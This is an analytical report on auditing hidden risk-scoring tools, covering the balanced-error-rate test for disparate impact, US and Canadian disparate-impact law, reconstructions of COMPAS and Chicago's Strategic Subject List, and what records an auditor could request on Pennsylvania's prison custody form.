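Feldman and colleagues propose a test that needs neither the weights nor the rule. If nobody could predict a person's race from the facts a form scores, no form using only those facts could treat the races very differently. So the auditor tries to predict race from those facts and measures how often the predictions are wrong.

Their measure is the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates in the two groups:

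$$\text{BER} = \frac{P(\text{guess majority} \mid \text{minority}) + P(\text{guess minority} \mid \text{majority})}{2}$$

Averaging the error rates of the groups matters when one group is small. If 90 percent of prisoners were white, guessing "white" every time would be right 90 percent of the time, but its balanced error rate would be 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin.

The test works by turning any rule into a way of guessing race. Let $\beta$ be the share of the minority that gets the good result, such as low custody. If the rule fails the 80 percent test, the share of the majority that gets it is at least $\beta/0.8$, or $1.25\beta$. Now guess that everyone with the good result is in the majority and everyone else is in the minority. The guess is wrong for a share $\beta$ of the minority and for at most $1-1.25\beta$ of the majority, so

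$$\text{BER} \le \frac{\beta + (1-1.25\beta)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{8}$$

Every rule with a disparate impact can therefore be used as a guesser at least this good. If the best possible guesser does worse than the threshold on the right, every rule that uses those inputs and gives the good result to a share $\beta$ of the minority passes the 80 percent test. Feldman and colleagues describe this as certifying the data, and they propose it partly because it would let a department keep its algorithm secret.

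The same reasoning limits the gap in percentage points. Any rule can be used to guess group membership by assigning everyone who succeeds to the majority and everyone else to the minority. The majority's success rate minus the minority's equals 1 minus twice the balanced error rate of those guesses. If the best guesser has a balanced error rate of 45 percent, no rule using the same inputs can produce a gap of more than 10 points.

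Failing the test proves much less than passing it. A low error rate shows only that some rule using these inputs could have a disparate impact, because the guesser itself could serve as that rule. The department's actual rule might give those inputs hardly any points.

Passing the test proves something only if the auditor tests all the inputs the tool uses. In the example with the hidden trait, group A does worse, and 40 percent of it avoids the high level, so the threshold for the balanced error rate is 0.5 − 0.4/8, or 45 percent. An auditor who could see the trait would guess "group A" for everyone who has it and be wrong about 40 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. The balanced error rate is then 35 percent, which is below the threshold, so the test correctly does not clear the rule. If the auditor has only a proxy that matches the trait 60 percent of the time, the error rate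 rises to 47 percent, and the test clears every rule that uses only the proxy. But the real rule uses the trait itself, and it lets 40 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B avoid the high level, a ratio of 0.57.

The researchers' data are incomplete, so the test can't rule out racial disparity in the Pennsylvania tool. It also can't cover discretionary overrides, because the reasons for them are not part of the form.

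The test is also not very informative when few people get the good result. If 5 percent of the minority got it, the threshold would be 49.4 percent, and almost any link between race and the inputs would push the error rate below that. Feldman and colleagues point out that an employer could make discrimination harder to detect by interviewing many minority applicants and hiring few of them, which lowers $\beta$.

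The best guesser can be hard to find in practice. A weak model makes race look less predictable than it is and may clear a data set that should fail. On a short form, the auditor can avoid this by guessing, for each profile, the group with the higher rate of that profile. But a profile that only one person has will always seem to identify that person's race, so the auditor should measure the error on people whose records were not used to make the guesses.

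Feldman and colleagues tried the test on 118 firefighters who took a promotion exam, 1,000 German credit applicants and about 49,000 people in a US income survey. They made 21 versions of each data set by removing the link between inputs and group to different degrees, then trained three standard classifiers on them. The test wrongly cleared only a few versions, all very close to the threshold. This is good evidence that the mathematics holds up with real, finite data. It doesn't show whether the test works when inputs are missing, because the classifiers and the test used the same inputs.

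Their method for removing the link can also help show whether a fairer rule would be as accurate. It moves each group's values on an input to a common distribution and keeps everyone's rank within their own group. Full repair lowered a balanced measure of accuracy from about 74 percent to 72 for the income survey, and from about 72 percent to 50, which is no better than guessing, for the credit data. The accuracy lost by using a less disparate rule therefore varies a great deal, and an auditor can't assume that it is small. On a prison form, the repair would mean scoring each person's record against others of the same race, and a US court would probably treat that as racial discrimination. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge a similar circularity in the firefighters' case.

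### Inseparable elements in employment law

The law determines which of these claims an auditor needs in court. The most detailed US rules on disparate impact come from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. It doesn't apply to custody levels, but it is a useful analogy because employers also combine tests, records and judgement.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department legal opinion, describes three steps in a disparate-impact case. The complainant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective practice with less impact.

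The first step requires more than a gap in final results. In *Wards Cove* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most cannery workers were not white, while most of the better jobs went to white people. The Supreme Court held that they had to identify the specific hiring practice responsible for the gap. For a prison tool, that would mean showing at least whether the gap arose in the score or in the overrides.

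A balanced final result is no defence either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 percent of Black candidates and 80 percent of white ones passed a written test for promotion. The employer then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones, but the Court held that those who had failed the test could still challenge it. By analogy, a prison system would still have to justify a racial gap in its scores even if staff cancelled out that gap in their final decisions.

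When Congress amended Title VII in 1991, it kept the requirement that plaintiffs identify a specific practice but added an exception. Under the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* section, if a plaintiff shows that the elements of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", a court may treat the whole process as one practice. The sponsors' memorandum cited height and weight requirements that together measure strength, as in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a case about hiring Alabama prison guards.

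Items that add up to one total look much like that example. If a court treated a scoring form as one practice, a racial gap in the scored levels would be enough at the first step, without knowing how many points each item carries. Overrides are harder to include in that practice, because a department that records both the scored and final levels has already separated them from the score.

It is less certain that secrecy alone would make the elements inseparable, because the department can separate its own items and a court could order it to hand over the weights. The argument is stronger if the department never kept the scored levels or the item answers, since then nobody can do the analysis. Either way, the person must still propose a specific alternative at the last step.

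The Office of Legal Counsel reads these requirements strictly. It argues that plaintiffs must show specific causation at the pleading stage, before they can demand the other side's documents. For a redacted tool, that would be nearly impossible, because the evidence of causation is in those documents. The Office also reads business necessity as requiring only a rational link to a valid purpose, which almost any prison classification form would have.

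### What applies to US prisoners

A prisoner who challenges a state's custody form on racial grounds has two main federal routes, the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act.

Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a disparate impact violates the Equal Protection Clause only if it results from a discriminatory purpose. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) held that knowing a rule will fall harder on one group is not the same as intending that result. A department could therefore measure the racial gap in its own tool and keep the tool without violating the clause.

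In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court considered a study of more than 2,000 murder cases in Georgia. After adjustment for many other factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times higher when the victim was white than when the victim was Black. The Court assumed that the study was valid but rejected McCleskey's claim because the study did not show that anyone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. A race coefficient from a surrogate model would face the same objection, and it may not measure the tool at all.

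A form that openly gave points for race would face a stricter legal test. In *Johnson v. California* (2005), the Court reviewed California's practice of assigning new prisoners to shared cells by race. It held that strict scrutiny applied, the most demanding test, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored policy. So it matters whether a coefficient reflects a race item on the form or a poorly measured trait. An auditor who confuses the two may allege explicit racial scoring, the one kind of claim that would succeed, on evidence that can't support it.

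Evidence about overrides may be the most useful in an equal protection case. *Arlington Heights* (1977) lists the kinds of evidence from which a court may infer discriminatory purpose, including departures from normal procedure and decisions that go against the factors the decision maker usually considers important. An override departs from the form's own result. If staff raised the levels of Black prisoners far more often than those of white prisoners with the same total score, and gave thin reasons, a court would have more evidence of purpose than a gap in final levels would provide.

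Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money, as state prison systems usually do. The Supreme Court has held that the statute itself bans only intentional discrimination, but for decades Justice Department regulations also barred recipients from using "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect. That wording closely fits a points-based custody form. But *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) held that private individuals could not sue under the regulations, so a prisoner with strong statistical evidence of a disparity could only ask the department to enforce them.

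### Federal enforcement after 2025

In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) then deleted the "criteria or methods of administration" provision from its regulations. The change took effect on 10 December 2025, the day it was published, without a public comment period. The department argued that the old rules went beyond the statute and pushed recipients to balance outcomes by race.

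This ended the only federal route for prisoners that did not require proof of intent, though the practical loss is probably smaller than that suggests. The department described its enforcement of these rules since *Sandoval* as "minimal and sporadic". It counted just over 100 active Title VI investigations and compliance reviews of its funding recipients for 2020 to 2024, and did not track how many concerned only disparate impact.

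The Department of Justice notes that, under the amended regulations, data on unequal outcomes can still help to prove intentional discrimination. It also kept a provision that funding recipients should have racial and ethnic data on their beneficiaries available for the department. That doesn't give the public a right to the data, but it makes it harder for a prison system to say that it keeps none. The law firm Pillsbury sees a tension between the new rule and the attorney general's July 2025 guidance, which recommended that funding recipients evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

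Other departments followed. The Department of Transportation (2026) removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules, effective 11 June 2026, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department dropped its rule in July.

Employment law has changed less, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII. That ban will remain unless the Supreme Court strikes it down or Congress intervenes, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*. In June 2026, an opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. Under those guidelines, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, employers could be liable "without regard to the employer's likely intent". The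 opinion did not amend the statute or end private lawsuits, according to Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*.

Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson replied that the opinion mischaracterises how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute's text and purpose (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026). Office of Legal Counsel opinions do not bind courts, so judges will have to settle the dispute.

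The commission has also moved to withdraw its guidelines, and sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The 80 percent rule comes from these guidelines. Withdrawing them would remove the official reason for choosing 80 percent, but an auditor could still run the test by Feldman and colleagues with another figure. For a required ratio of $\tau$, the threshold becomes

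$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\tau}-1\right)$$

If the disparate-impact cutoff is raised from 80 to 90 percent and 40 percent of the minority get the good result, the threshold for the balanced error rate in predicting race from the inputs rises from 45 percent to about 47.8 percent, so the inputs have to reveal less about race to pass.

### *Ewert v. Canada*

Canadian law allowed Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man in federal custody, to challenge five psychological and actuarial tools without proving racial disparity. The prison service used the tools to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Ewert argued that nobody had shown they were accurate for Indigenous people. The Custody Rating Scale was not among the five.

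The dispute was about the lack of evidence on whether a given score meant the same thing for an Indigenous prisoner as for anyone else. Hidden weights were not the issue, since the psychologists who used the tools knew how to score them. Publishing the points would not have supplied the missing evidence, which requires outcome data for each group.

The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 2018 that the service had broken its governing statute, which requires it to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The service had known for years of concerns that the tools might be culturally biased, but had kept using them without researching whether they were. The court treated that failure as the breach, so Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were biased.

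Ewert argued that the tools violated the rights to liberty and equality in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The court rejected these claims because the record did not establish that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners.

The difference is who has to produce the evidence. Under the Canadian statute, the service must check its tools, and an outsider can win by showing that it did not. Title VI and the Equal Protection Clause put no such duty on American prison departments, so an outsider there has to prove discrimination from whatever records the department releases. However, the Canadian court only declared that the service had breached its duty, and did not order it to stop using the tools.

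## How have reconstructions of other hidden scores fared?

Pennsylvania has never released its form, so nobody outside the department can compare the 2021 models with it. Two better-known hidden scores allow a partial check, because some information about the true rule became public after outsiders had tried to infer it. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that US courts and jails use to predict reoffending. The Strategic Subject List was a Chicago police system that scored people on their risk of shooting someone or being shot.

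### The COMPAS formula and the Florida data

Northpointe, which owns COMPAS, now trades as equivant. Its software turns a person's record and questionnaire answers into a raw score that can take any value, then converts it to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population. It produces separate scores for general and violent reoffending.

The public COMPAS data come from the news organisation ProPublica, whose *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's reporters fitted a logistic regression to the scores. The organisation's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score after adjustment for factors such as criminal history.

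Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that this result depends on how the regression treats age. ProPublica sorted people into three broad age bands, which assumes that age makes no difference within a band. If scores fall steeply with age among the young, and Black defendants in the youngest band are younger on average than the others in it, the race coefficient will include part of the age effect.

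To find out how the score really depends on age, Rudin and colleagues started from the company's guide for practitioners, which prints a formula for the violent score:

$$\text{score} = -w_1(\text{age}) - w_2(\text{age at first arrest}) + w_3 V + w_4 E + w_5 N$$

$V$ stands for history of violence, $E$ for problems with work and education, and $N$ for history of noncompliance, such as breaking probation. The weights are secret, and $V$, $E$ and $N$ are themselves hidden scores that the software calculates from several answers each. Rudin and colleagues could work out 8 of the 9 answers behind $V$, 3 of the 5 behind $N$ and none of the 12 behind $E$.

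With so much missing, an ordinary regression would mistake part of the effect of the employment answers for an effect of youth.

### Reading the age effect off the lowest scores

Rudin and colleagues got around this by looking only at the lowest score at each age. In the printed formula, only the two age terms can lower a score. A 30-year-old who was first arrested at 30 and has the least risky answer to every other question therefore has the lowest possible score for that age, and age alone determines that score. The lowest scores at each age thus show the effect of age, whatever the other answers add to higher scores.

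The whole result depends on the assumption that there is one such person at most ages. Rudin and colleagues could check this for criminal records but not for work and education. If the assumption holds, the missing answers don't invalidate the result, even if they are strongly correlated with age.

The same method would work on a prison form if the department released people's total scores. On the Massachusetts form for women, the lowest possible total is 1 for a woman of 38 or younger and −1 for an older woman. An auditor could subtract one from the other to find the 2-point deduction for age, without knowing any other weight. The auditor couldn't find it from these two women's custody levels, because both totals lead to minimum custody.

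If the printed formula were correct, the lowest COMPAS scores would lie on a straight line. They lie on a curve instead. Rudin and colleagues approximated it with straight pieces:

| Age | Fall in violent score per extra year |
|---|---|
| Up to about 22 | 0.205 |
| About 22 to 34 | 0.070 |
| About 35 to 48 | 0.040 |
| Over 48 | 0.026 |

A year of age therefore matters about eight times as much at 20 as at 50. The slope of the general score's curve changes less, from 0.056 a year below age 33 to 0.021 a year after about 50.

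On these figures, the violent score falls by about 0.7 points between the ages of 19 and 24, as much as over the following ten years. A regression with one band for everyone under 25 would treat 19- and 24-year-olds as the same age.

The curves are based on few people, 92 for the violent score and 100 for the general one. For each score, Rudin and colleagues also removed fewer than ten people who were clearly below the curve, assuming their recorded ages were wrong. That is reasonable, but it shows how sensitive the method is to errors, since a single mistyped age can create a false minimum.

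The untested part of the assumption is a bigger concern. If every 19-year-old in the file had some points for work and education, because few people that age have finished their schooling and found a stable job, the lowest scores at 19 would include those points. The curve would then look steepest among the young, as it does, even if the real age effect were a straight line. One 19-year-old without such points would prevent this, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the file contains one.

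The lowest scores also can't separate the effect of age from that of age at first arrest, since the two ages are equal for the people who define the curve. If each lowered the score by 0.02 points per year, the curve would be −1.6 at age 40. A 40-year-old first arrested at 18 would get −0.8 for age and −0.36 for age at first arrest, a total of −1.16. Subtracting the curve from this person's score would leave 0.44 points that seem to come from something other than age.

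### The company's reply

Two employees of the company, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied in the same journal. According to Rudin, Wang and Coker's *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Jackson and Mendoza called the printed formula "a clearly informal description" and wrote that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Their reply comes close to conceding that the software transforms age before weighting it, which makes it less likely that the bend is only a product of missing answers. It doesn't confirm where the curve bends or how sharply.

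The reply cast more doubt on the finding that the scores seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history once the age curve was subtracted. Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, but Jackson and Mendoza explained that COMPAS counts arrests. The two counts can differ widely. For example, one person in the Florida file had 7 arrests and 28 charges. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis of the general score with arrests, the link between the score and criminal history became somewhat clearer, and they thought that cleaner records might allow them to recover it.

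Jackson and Mendoza also objected to how the paper tested for any age effect beyond the curve. It compared models with and without age, and their errors were almost the same (0.507 and 0.513 for the most accurate method on the general score). But both kinds of model included age at first arrest, which is a strong indicator of age. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none.

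Even the number of inputs was disputed. Researchers often wrote that COMPAS uses 137 variables, the number of questions in its questionnaire. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a 2018 article that used this figure, put the number at six and explained that most of the rest measure a person's needs. It didn't list the six, and the printed formula for the violent score has five terms, which draw on up to 26 of the questionnaire answers. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 study of a county jail, still describes the risk classifications as combining information from 137 questions.

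The weights remain secret from defendants, although the company says every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and scoring rules. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues welcomed the company's move to make its model public under patent.

### Does COMPAS depend on race?

Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. Their main evidence is that race barely helped to predict the rest of each score after they subtracted the age curve. For the general score, adding race to a linear model reduced its typical error from 0.573 to 0.562.

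Even an improvement this small could reflect a sizeable gap between racial groups. The squared errors differ by about 0.0125. If two racial groups' scores differ by $d$ points after adjustment, race can account for at most $d^2/4$ of the squared error, so $d$ must be at least about 0.22 points. On the researchers' curve for the general score, that equals the effect of being four years younger for anyone under 33.

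A gap of this size is still not evidence that the formula uses race, because the 12 missing answers on work and education could produce it. Rudin and colleagues expected those answers to be correlated with race. They cite an analysis that searched all the models that approximate COMPAS well for the ones that depend most and least on race. The data allow a range of estimates of how much the formula depends on race, so ProPublica's regression did not establish a racial effect, and the reanalysis did not show that the effect is weak. Obtaining the questionnaire answers would narrow that range far more than fitting another model to the same file.

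Errors in the records add to the uncertainty. One person with 22 arrests and 40 charges had a violent score of 1, the lowest possible. The software may give such a record few points, or someone may have entered it wrongly. Rudin and colleagues could not tell which, though a correct copy of the formula would have settled it in minutes. If staff got 1 percent of answers wrong, independently of each other, about 23 percent of people would have at least one error among the 26 answers that can affect the violent score. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) documents many such measurement errors and biases in pretrial risk assessment data, and warns against using the data to compare algorithms without considering how the justice system produced it.

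### Chicago's list

A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology built Chicago's list for the police. It scored people from 0 to 500 on their chance of being the victim or offender in a shooting over the next 18 months. In 2017, after a legal fight with the *Chicago Sun-Times*, the department released the scores and inputs for 398,684 people, without their names, but kept the formula secret, calling it proprietary.

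Outsiders analysed the file within weeks. *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (The New York Times, 2017) used a linear regression to predict the scores very accurately. The score fell by about 40 points for every decade of age, and nobody over 30 was in the top category, which started at 480. Having been shot or assaulted raised the score much more than arrests for weapons or drugs did, and gang affiliation had hardly any effect. *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (Posadas, 2017), a separate analysis for the research group Upturn, found that age accounted for about 89 percent of the variance in scores.

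The 89 percent figure is a share of the variance in scores, which depends on how common each answer is as well as on how many points it carries, so it doesn't measure the weights alone. Suppose the score falls by 4 points per year of age, ages have a standard deviation of 12 years, and 1 percent of people have been shot, which adds 60 points. Being shot then counts as much as being 15 years younger, but it explains less than 2 percent of the variance because it happened to so few people.

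This regression had much better data than the Pennsylvania models. The score had hundreds of possible values, and the department had released the inputs, so outsiders didn't have to find stand-ins. But nobody could interpret one input, a number between −8.2 and 7.3 for each person's "trend" in recent criminal activity. The department had never explained how it calculated this number, although Posadas found that it heavily influences the score. Outsiders could estimate how many points a unit of trend was worth without knowing what a person would have to do to change it.

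### What the Chicago inspector general found

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) made it possible to check some of these findings. It reviewed the fifth version of the model, the one behind the 2017 file, and the sixth and last, called the Crime and Victimization Risk Model. It listed the inputs to both and confirmed that younger age was associated with higher scores. The weights have never been published. When the police department announced in August 2019 that it would shut the programme down, it had not yet received the model from the university, so it could not have published the whole formula.

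The advisory also clarified whether the score used gang affiliation. In 2017 the mayor's office said that the latest version no longer did, while the police department told Chicago magazine that gang affiliation was one of eight factors. According to the inspector general, the fifth version used it and the sixth did not, so the two offices may have been describing different versions. The regression had correctly shown that gang affiliation had little effect on the score. But an auditor who concluded from this that the police ignored it would have been wrong, because the version in the file did use it.

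Posadas counted 133,474 people in the file who seemed never to have been arrested, more than a third of the total, and concluded that this contradicted the department's claim that everyone on the list had an arrest record. The inspector general found that the model scored everyone arrested in the previous four years and nobody else. Victims who had never been arrested were left out because they had no identification number in the police records. The file most likely counted only certain kinds of arrest, such as those for violence, drugs or weapons. Posadas had read the numbers correctly, but the people with zeros in every column had probably been arrested for something the file didn't count, such as a driving offence.

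Other facts in the advisory could not have come from any analysis of a single file, however good:

- The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Posadas had reported in 2017 that it recalculated them every day.
- People kept their scores after four years without an arrest, although they no longer met the condition for having one.
- The records contained crimes dated after the person's death, and some people had more weapons incidents in the last four years than in the last ten.

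The input list also changes the meaning of the age effect. The *Times* described the most important factor as the age of the potential victim or offender, but the model used age at the latest arrest. Someone last arrested at 25 and never arrested again would not move down the list by getting older. If the police arrested the same person again at 35, the age input alone would lower the score by about 40 points, though the new arrest could raise it through other inputs. Both descriptions fit the scores in the file equally well, but they imply different changes in a person's score over time.

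The regression also could not detect most of the racial disparity. The department said that the model did not use race, and nothing in the released inputs contradicts this. Yet Chicago magazine calculated that 56 percent of Black men aged 20 to 29 in the city had a score. The inspector general noted that the racial make-up of the list matched that of arrests. A regression on the file compares people who already have scores, so it can't detect a disparity in who gets one. This problem is smaller for a prison form, because nearly everyone who arrives gets a score.

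Frequent revisions also made the list harder to audit. Slides published by the National Academies describe the first version as a regression on a person's links to homicide victims through shared arrests. Police put the 426 top-ranked people on the original list, which included 3 of the 405 people killed in the city during an evaluation from March 2013 to 2014. By the fifth version, the developers had dropped the links to homicide victims. The department's only training material for commanders, written for the third version, still described them as an input, so an auditor who relied on it would have modelled the wrong rule.

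### Which findings held up

| What outsiders inferred | What it depended on | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS scores fall with age along a curve | At most ages, someone has the lowest-risk answer to everything else | The company called its straight-line formula informal |
| COMPAS depends weakly on criminal history | Charges are what the software counts | It counts arrests, and the link became clearer |
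| COMPAS depends weakly on race, or strongly | The missing answers on work and education don't distort the result | Nothing that settles it |
| Younger people score higher on Chicago's list | The released inputs are nearly complete | The inspector general confirmed it |
| Gang affiliation adds little in Chicago | A linear model is close to the real one | It was an input to that version, and the next one dropped it |
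| A third of Chicago's list had never been arrested | A zero in the file means no arrest | Everyone scored had been arrested |

The two age findings held up best. In both cases age was a strong influence, took many values and was mostly accurate in the records, and outsiders could see a detailed score rather than a few levels. Pennsylvania's researchers had only the levels. Their closest equivalent to the age findings is that institutional adjustment matters, since the file appears to contain the department's own figure for it.

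Claims that an input hardly matters have held up less well, because an input can look unimportant when the auditor has measured it badly. The COMPAS researchers used the right variable but in the wrong units. The Pennsylvania researchers apparently made a larger error by replacing criminal history with a figure derived from the current offence. Their finding that prior record had little effect therefore deserves less trust than their findings about adjustment and misconduct.

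Official descriptions were also unreliable, though the tools' owners had not necessarily meant to mislead anyone. Northpointe simplified its formula for practitioners, and Chicago's police failed to update their training material. The public list of Pennsylvania's items is more than twenty years old, so an auditor should test it against the records before building a model on it.

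## What should an auditor ask for?

An auditor would learn more from the blank form, with its points and cutpoints, than from any reconstruction, but state courts have repeatedly let Pennsylvania's department withhold it. The auditor must therefore choose among smaller disclosures. Some would be nearly as informative as the form, and others would place almost no burden on the department.

### Total scores

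The most valuable record is each person's total score, alongside the answers that staff entered, because each total gives the auditor an equation for the weights. On the three-item form, a person with only one "yes" scores 4 if it is for the violent offence, 3 if it is for a prior term, and 2 if it is for being under 25. The auditor can work out all three weights from these three totals, whereas the risk levels of a million people could not rule out a form that gives 1 point for each "yes". If the auditor doesn't know that a "no" scores nothing, a fourth person with no "yes" answers shows the starting total.

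In general, the auditor needs records for as many people as there are unknown numbers, and their profiles must be independent, meaning that nobody's total can be worked out from the others'. Someone with both a violent offence and a prior term should total 7, so their record adds nothing new about the weights. It is still useful as a check, because a recorded total of 8 would mean that either the form does more than add up points or somebody made a mistake.

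On the Massachusetts form, an auditor could work out everyone's total from 16 women, one as a starting point and 15 who each differ from her in one answer.

An auditor can also use the totals to find the cutpoints, by looking up the lowest total at each level, and to spot rules that do more than add up points. In Utah, a man with 9 points can be at a more restrictive level than a man with 16, which would be obvious from a list of totals and scored levels.

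Pennsylvania's department has these totals, which its manual calls the "PACT raw score". Anyone with both the totals and the answers could work out the form, so the department can object to releasing them for the same reason it withholds the form. Totals without the answers would reveal much less but would still allow a fair comparison of override rates by race.

### Other records worth requesting

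The table lists the other disclosures, roughly in order of how much they would settle.

| Disclosure | Problem it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scored level, separate from the final level | The auditor mistakes overrides for points | Very low |
| Override codes and reasons | Mandatory and discretionary overrides look the same | Written reasons may mention informants or illnesses |
| Answers as staff entered them | Rough stand-ins and missing items | The answers can identify people |
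| Cutpoints and version dates | The weights have no scale, and old and new rules get mixed | Low for dates, some for cutpoints |
| Levels for invented files | Some combinations never occur among real prisoners | No privacy cost, but enough answers reveal the rule |

The scored level offers the best tradeoff between usefulness to an auditor and disclosure about the form. It reveals no more about the form than the final level already does, and an auditor who has it needs no assumptions about error rates.

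Override codes need definitions as well. The Utah Department of Corrections' *Inmate Classification* names separate overrides for escape risk, notoriety, a prisoner's own safety and medical conditions, which is about the level of detail an auditor needs. But its "administrative override" is discretionary, and staff can use it only to lower someone's level.

The item answers pose the greatest privacy risk. The Pennsylvania Department of Corrections held about 38,000 people at the end of 2025. If each of the nine items on the initial form had only three possible answers, there would be 19,683 combinations, or fewer than two people per combination on average. Many prisoners would have a unique set of answers. Someone who knew a prisoner's offence, age and sentence from court records could find that prisoner's row and read how they behaved in earlier custody. The department can reduce this risk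 by releasing the form's own bands, such as an age group instead of a birth date. The auditor loses little, because everyone in a band gets the same points.

Version dates reveal nothing about the scoring, so refusing to release them would be hard to defend. Cutpoints help more, because knowing both narrowed the possible weights for the three-item form to four sets.

Invented files are most informative near a cutpoint. The auditor can find a cutpoint with Lowd and Meek's method, changing a medium-scoring file one answer at a time to match a minimum-scoring file. On a nine-item form, the level must change within nine steps. The files just before and after the change are close to the cutpoint, and small variations on them show how the other answers compare in their effect on the score.

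### Would prisoners game a known form?

The department argues that prisoners who knew the scoring would manipulate it. A state appeals court, the Commonwealth Court, accepted this argument in *Francis E. Weaver v. Department of Corrections* (1997). It found that the PACT manual would normally count as a public record because it sets out how staff must evaluate prisoners, but compared it to police procedures for sobriety checkpoints, since drivers who knew those procedures could avoid the checkpoints. In *Raymond J. Smolsky v. Department of Corrections* (2011), the court extended this reasoning to the blank form. In *C. Picarella, Jr. v. DOC (OOR)* (2021), a department supervisor declared that a prisoner who manipulated the tool could get into a less secure prison and try to escape.

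The checkpoint is a poor comparison for most of the form because a prisoner can't undo a conviction the way a driver can take another road. Seven of the nine items on Pennsylvania's initial form are already settled when the counsellor starts scoring. The other two are marital status and employment, which counsellors generally took from the prisoner's own account in 1992.

Charles Picarella, the prisoner in the 2021 case, argued that manipulation was impossible because prisoners supply none of the information. His claim is too strong if counsellors still rely on prisoners' own accounts, but the department could check those accounts, or stop scoring marital status, without hiding the rest of the form.

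The yearly form is different because six of its ten items depend on conduct in prison, such as disciplinary reports, work and programmes. To game these items, a prisoner would mostly have to break fewer rules and finish programmes, which the department says it wants.

Exact points raise a more serious worry. Under the 1992 ranges, someone with 14 points would know they could add eight more and stay in medium custody, so they might expect a minor offence to have no consequences. A patient prisoner could also behave well until an old report expired, then escape from a less secure prison. But secrecy does little to prevent this second plan. Prisoners can guess that good behaviour lowers custody, and the list of items the department gave legislators in 2000 already mentions the 18-month limit on past reports. Staff can also override the score of someone they suspect.

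Massachusetts, Oklahoma and Canada's federal prison service all publish their forms. Utah publishes its cutpoints, gives each prisoner a copy of the completed assessment and lets them challenge the result. These systems are the place to look for evidence of whether publication causes serious trouble.

None of the three Pennsylvania opinions cites a case of gaming, in Pennsylvania or elsewhere. Raymond Smolsky, who already had an old copy of the form, pointed this out to the court, which replied that the copy was out of date and that prisoners could still use the current form to manipulate decisions. The lack of examples doesn't prove that gaming never happens, because the department could win without producing one. Comparing escapes and assaults before and after a state published its form would give either side much better evidence.

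### Routes to the records

Pennsylvania's Right-to-Know Law presumes that agency records are public, and the agency has to prove that an exemption applies. One exemption protects personal security, and another covers law enforcement records whose release would probably threaten public safety. In *Picarella*, the court relied only on the personal security exemption.

A more recent case, *Myers et al v. DOC* (2025), is encouraging for requesters. A Philadelphia advocacy group and an individual asked for a policy on levels of parole supervision. A parole official declared that parolees would use it to manipulate their risk assessments. The court read the policy in private, found the official's warnings largely speculative, and ordered the department to release it, allowing redactions only for the titles of officials who approve supervision levels.

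The opinion in *Picarella* mentions no such private reading, so a new requester should ask for one. But it might not be enough, because the parole policy contained general guidance and no details of the assessments, whereas the PACT section includes the scoring forms. In *Myers*, the court also distinguished a 2010 case in which it had let the parole board withhold its strategies for supervising sex offenders. *Myers*, *Smolsky* and *Picarella* are all unreported opinions, so they can persuade later courts but don't bind them.

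The wording of a request matters because requesters can't change it on appeal. Picarella asked for "quantitative scoring instrument(s)", seemed to narrow this to a blank form on appeal, and lost that argument. Agencies also don't have to create records or compile them in a new way, so an auditor can't use this law to make the department score invented files, and should ask separately for each field it already keeps. A bad-faith refusal can be expensive. In 2020 the state's Supreme Court upheld sanctions and $118,458 in legal fees against the department in an unrelated records case, according to Prison Legal News.

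A research agreement is a better route to the item answers because it can require researchers to protect them. Dhar and colleagues used the department's research request form for their study of parole. An auditor studying the PACT could request the total score and time to release. The weakness is that the department decides whom to approve.

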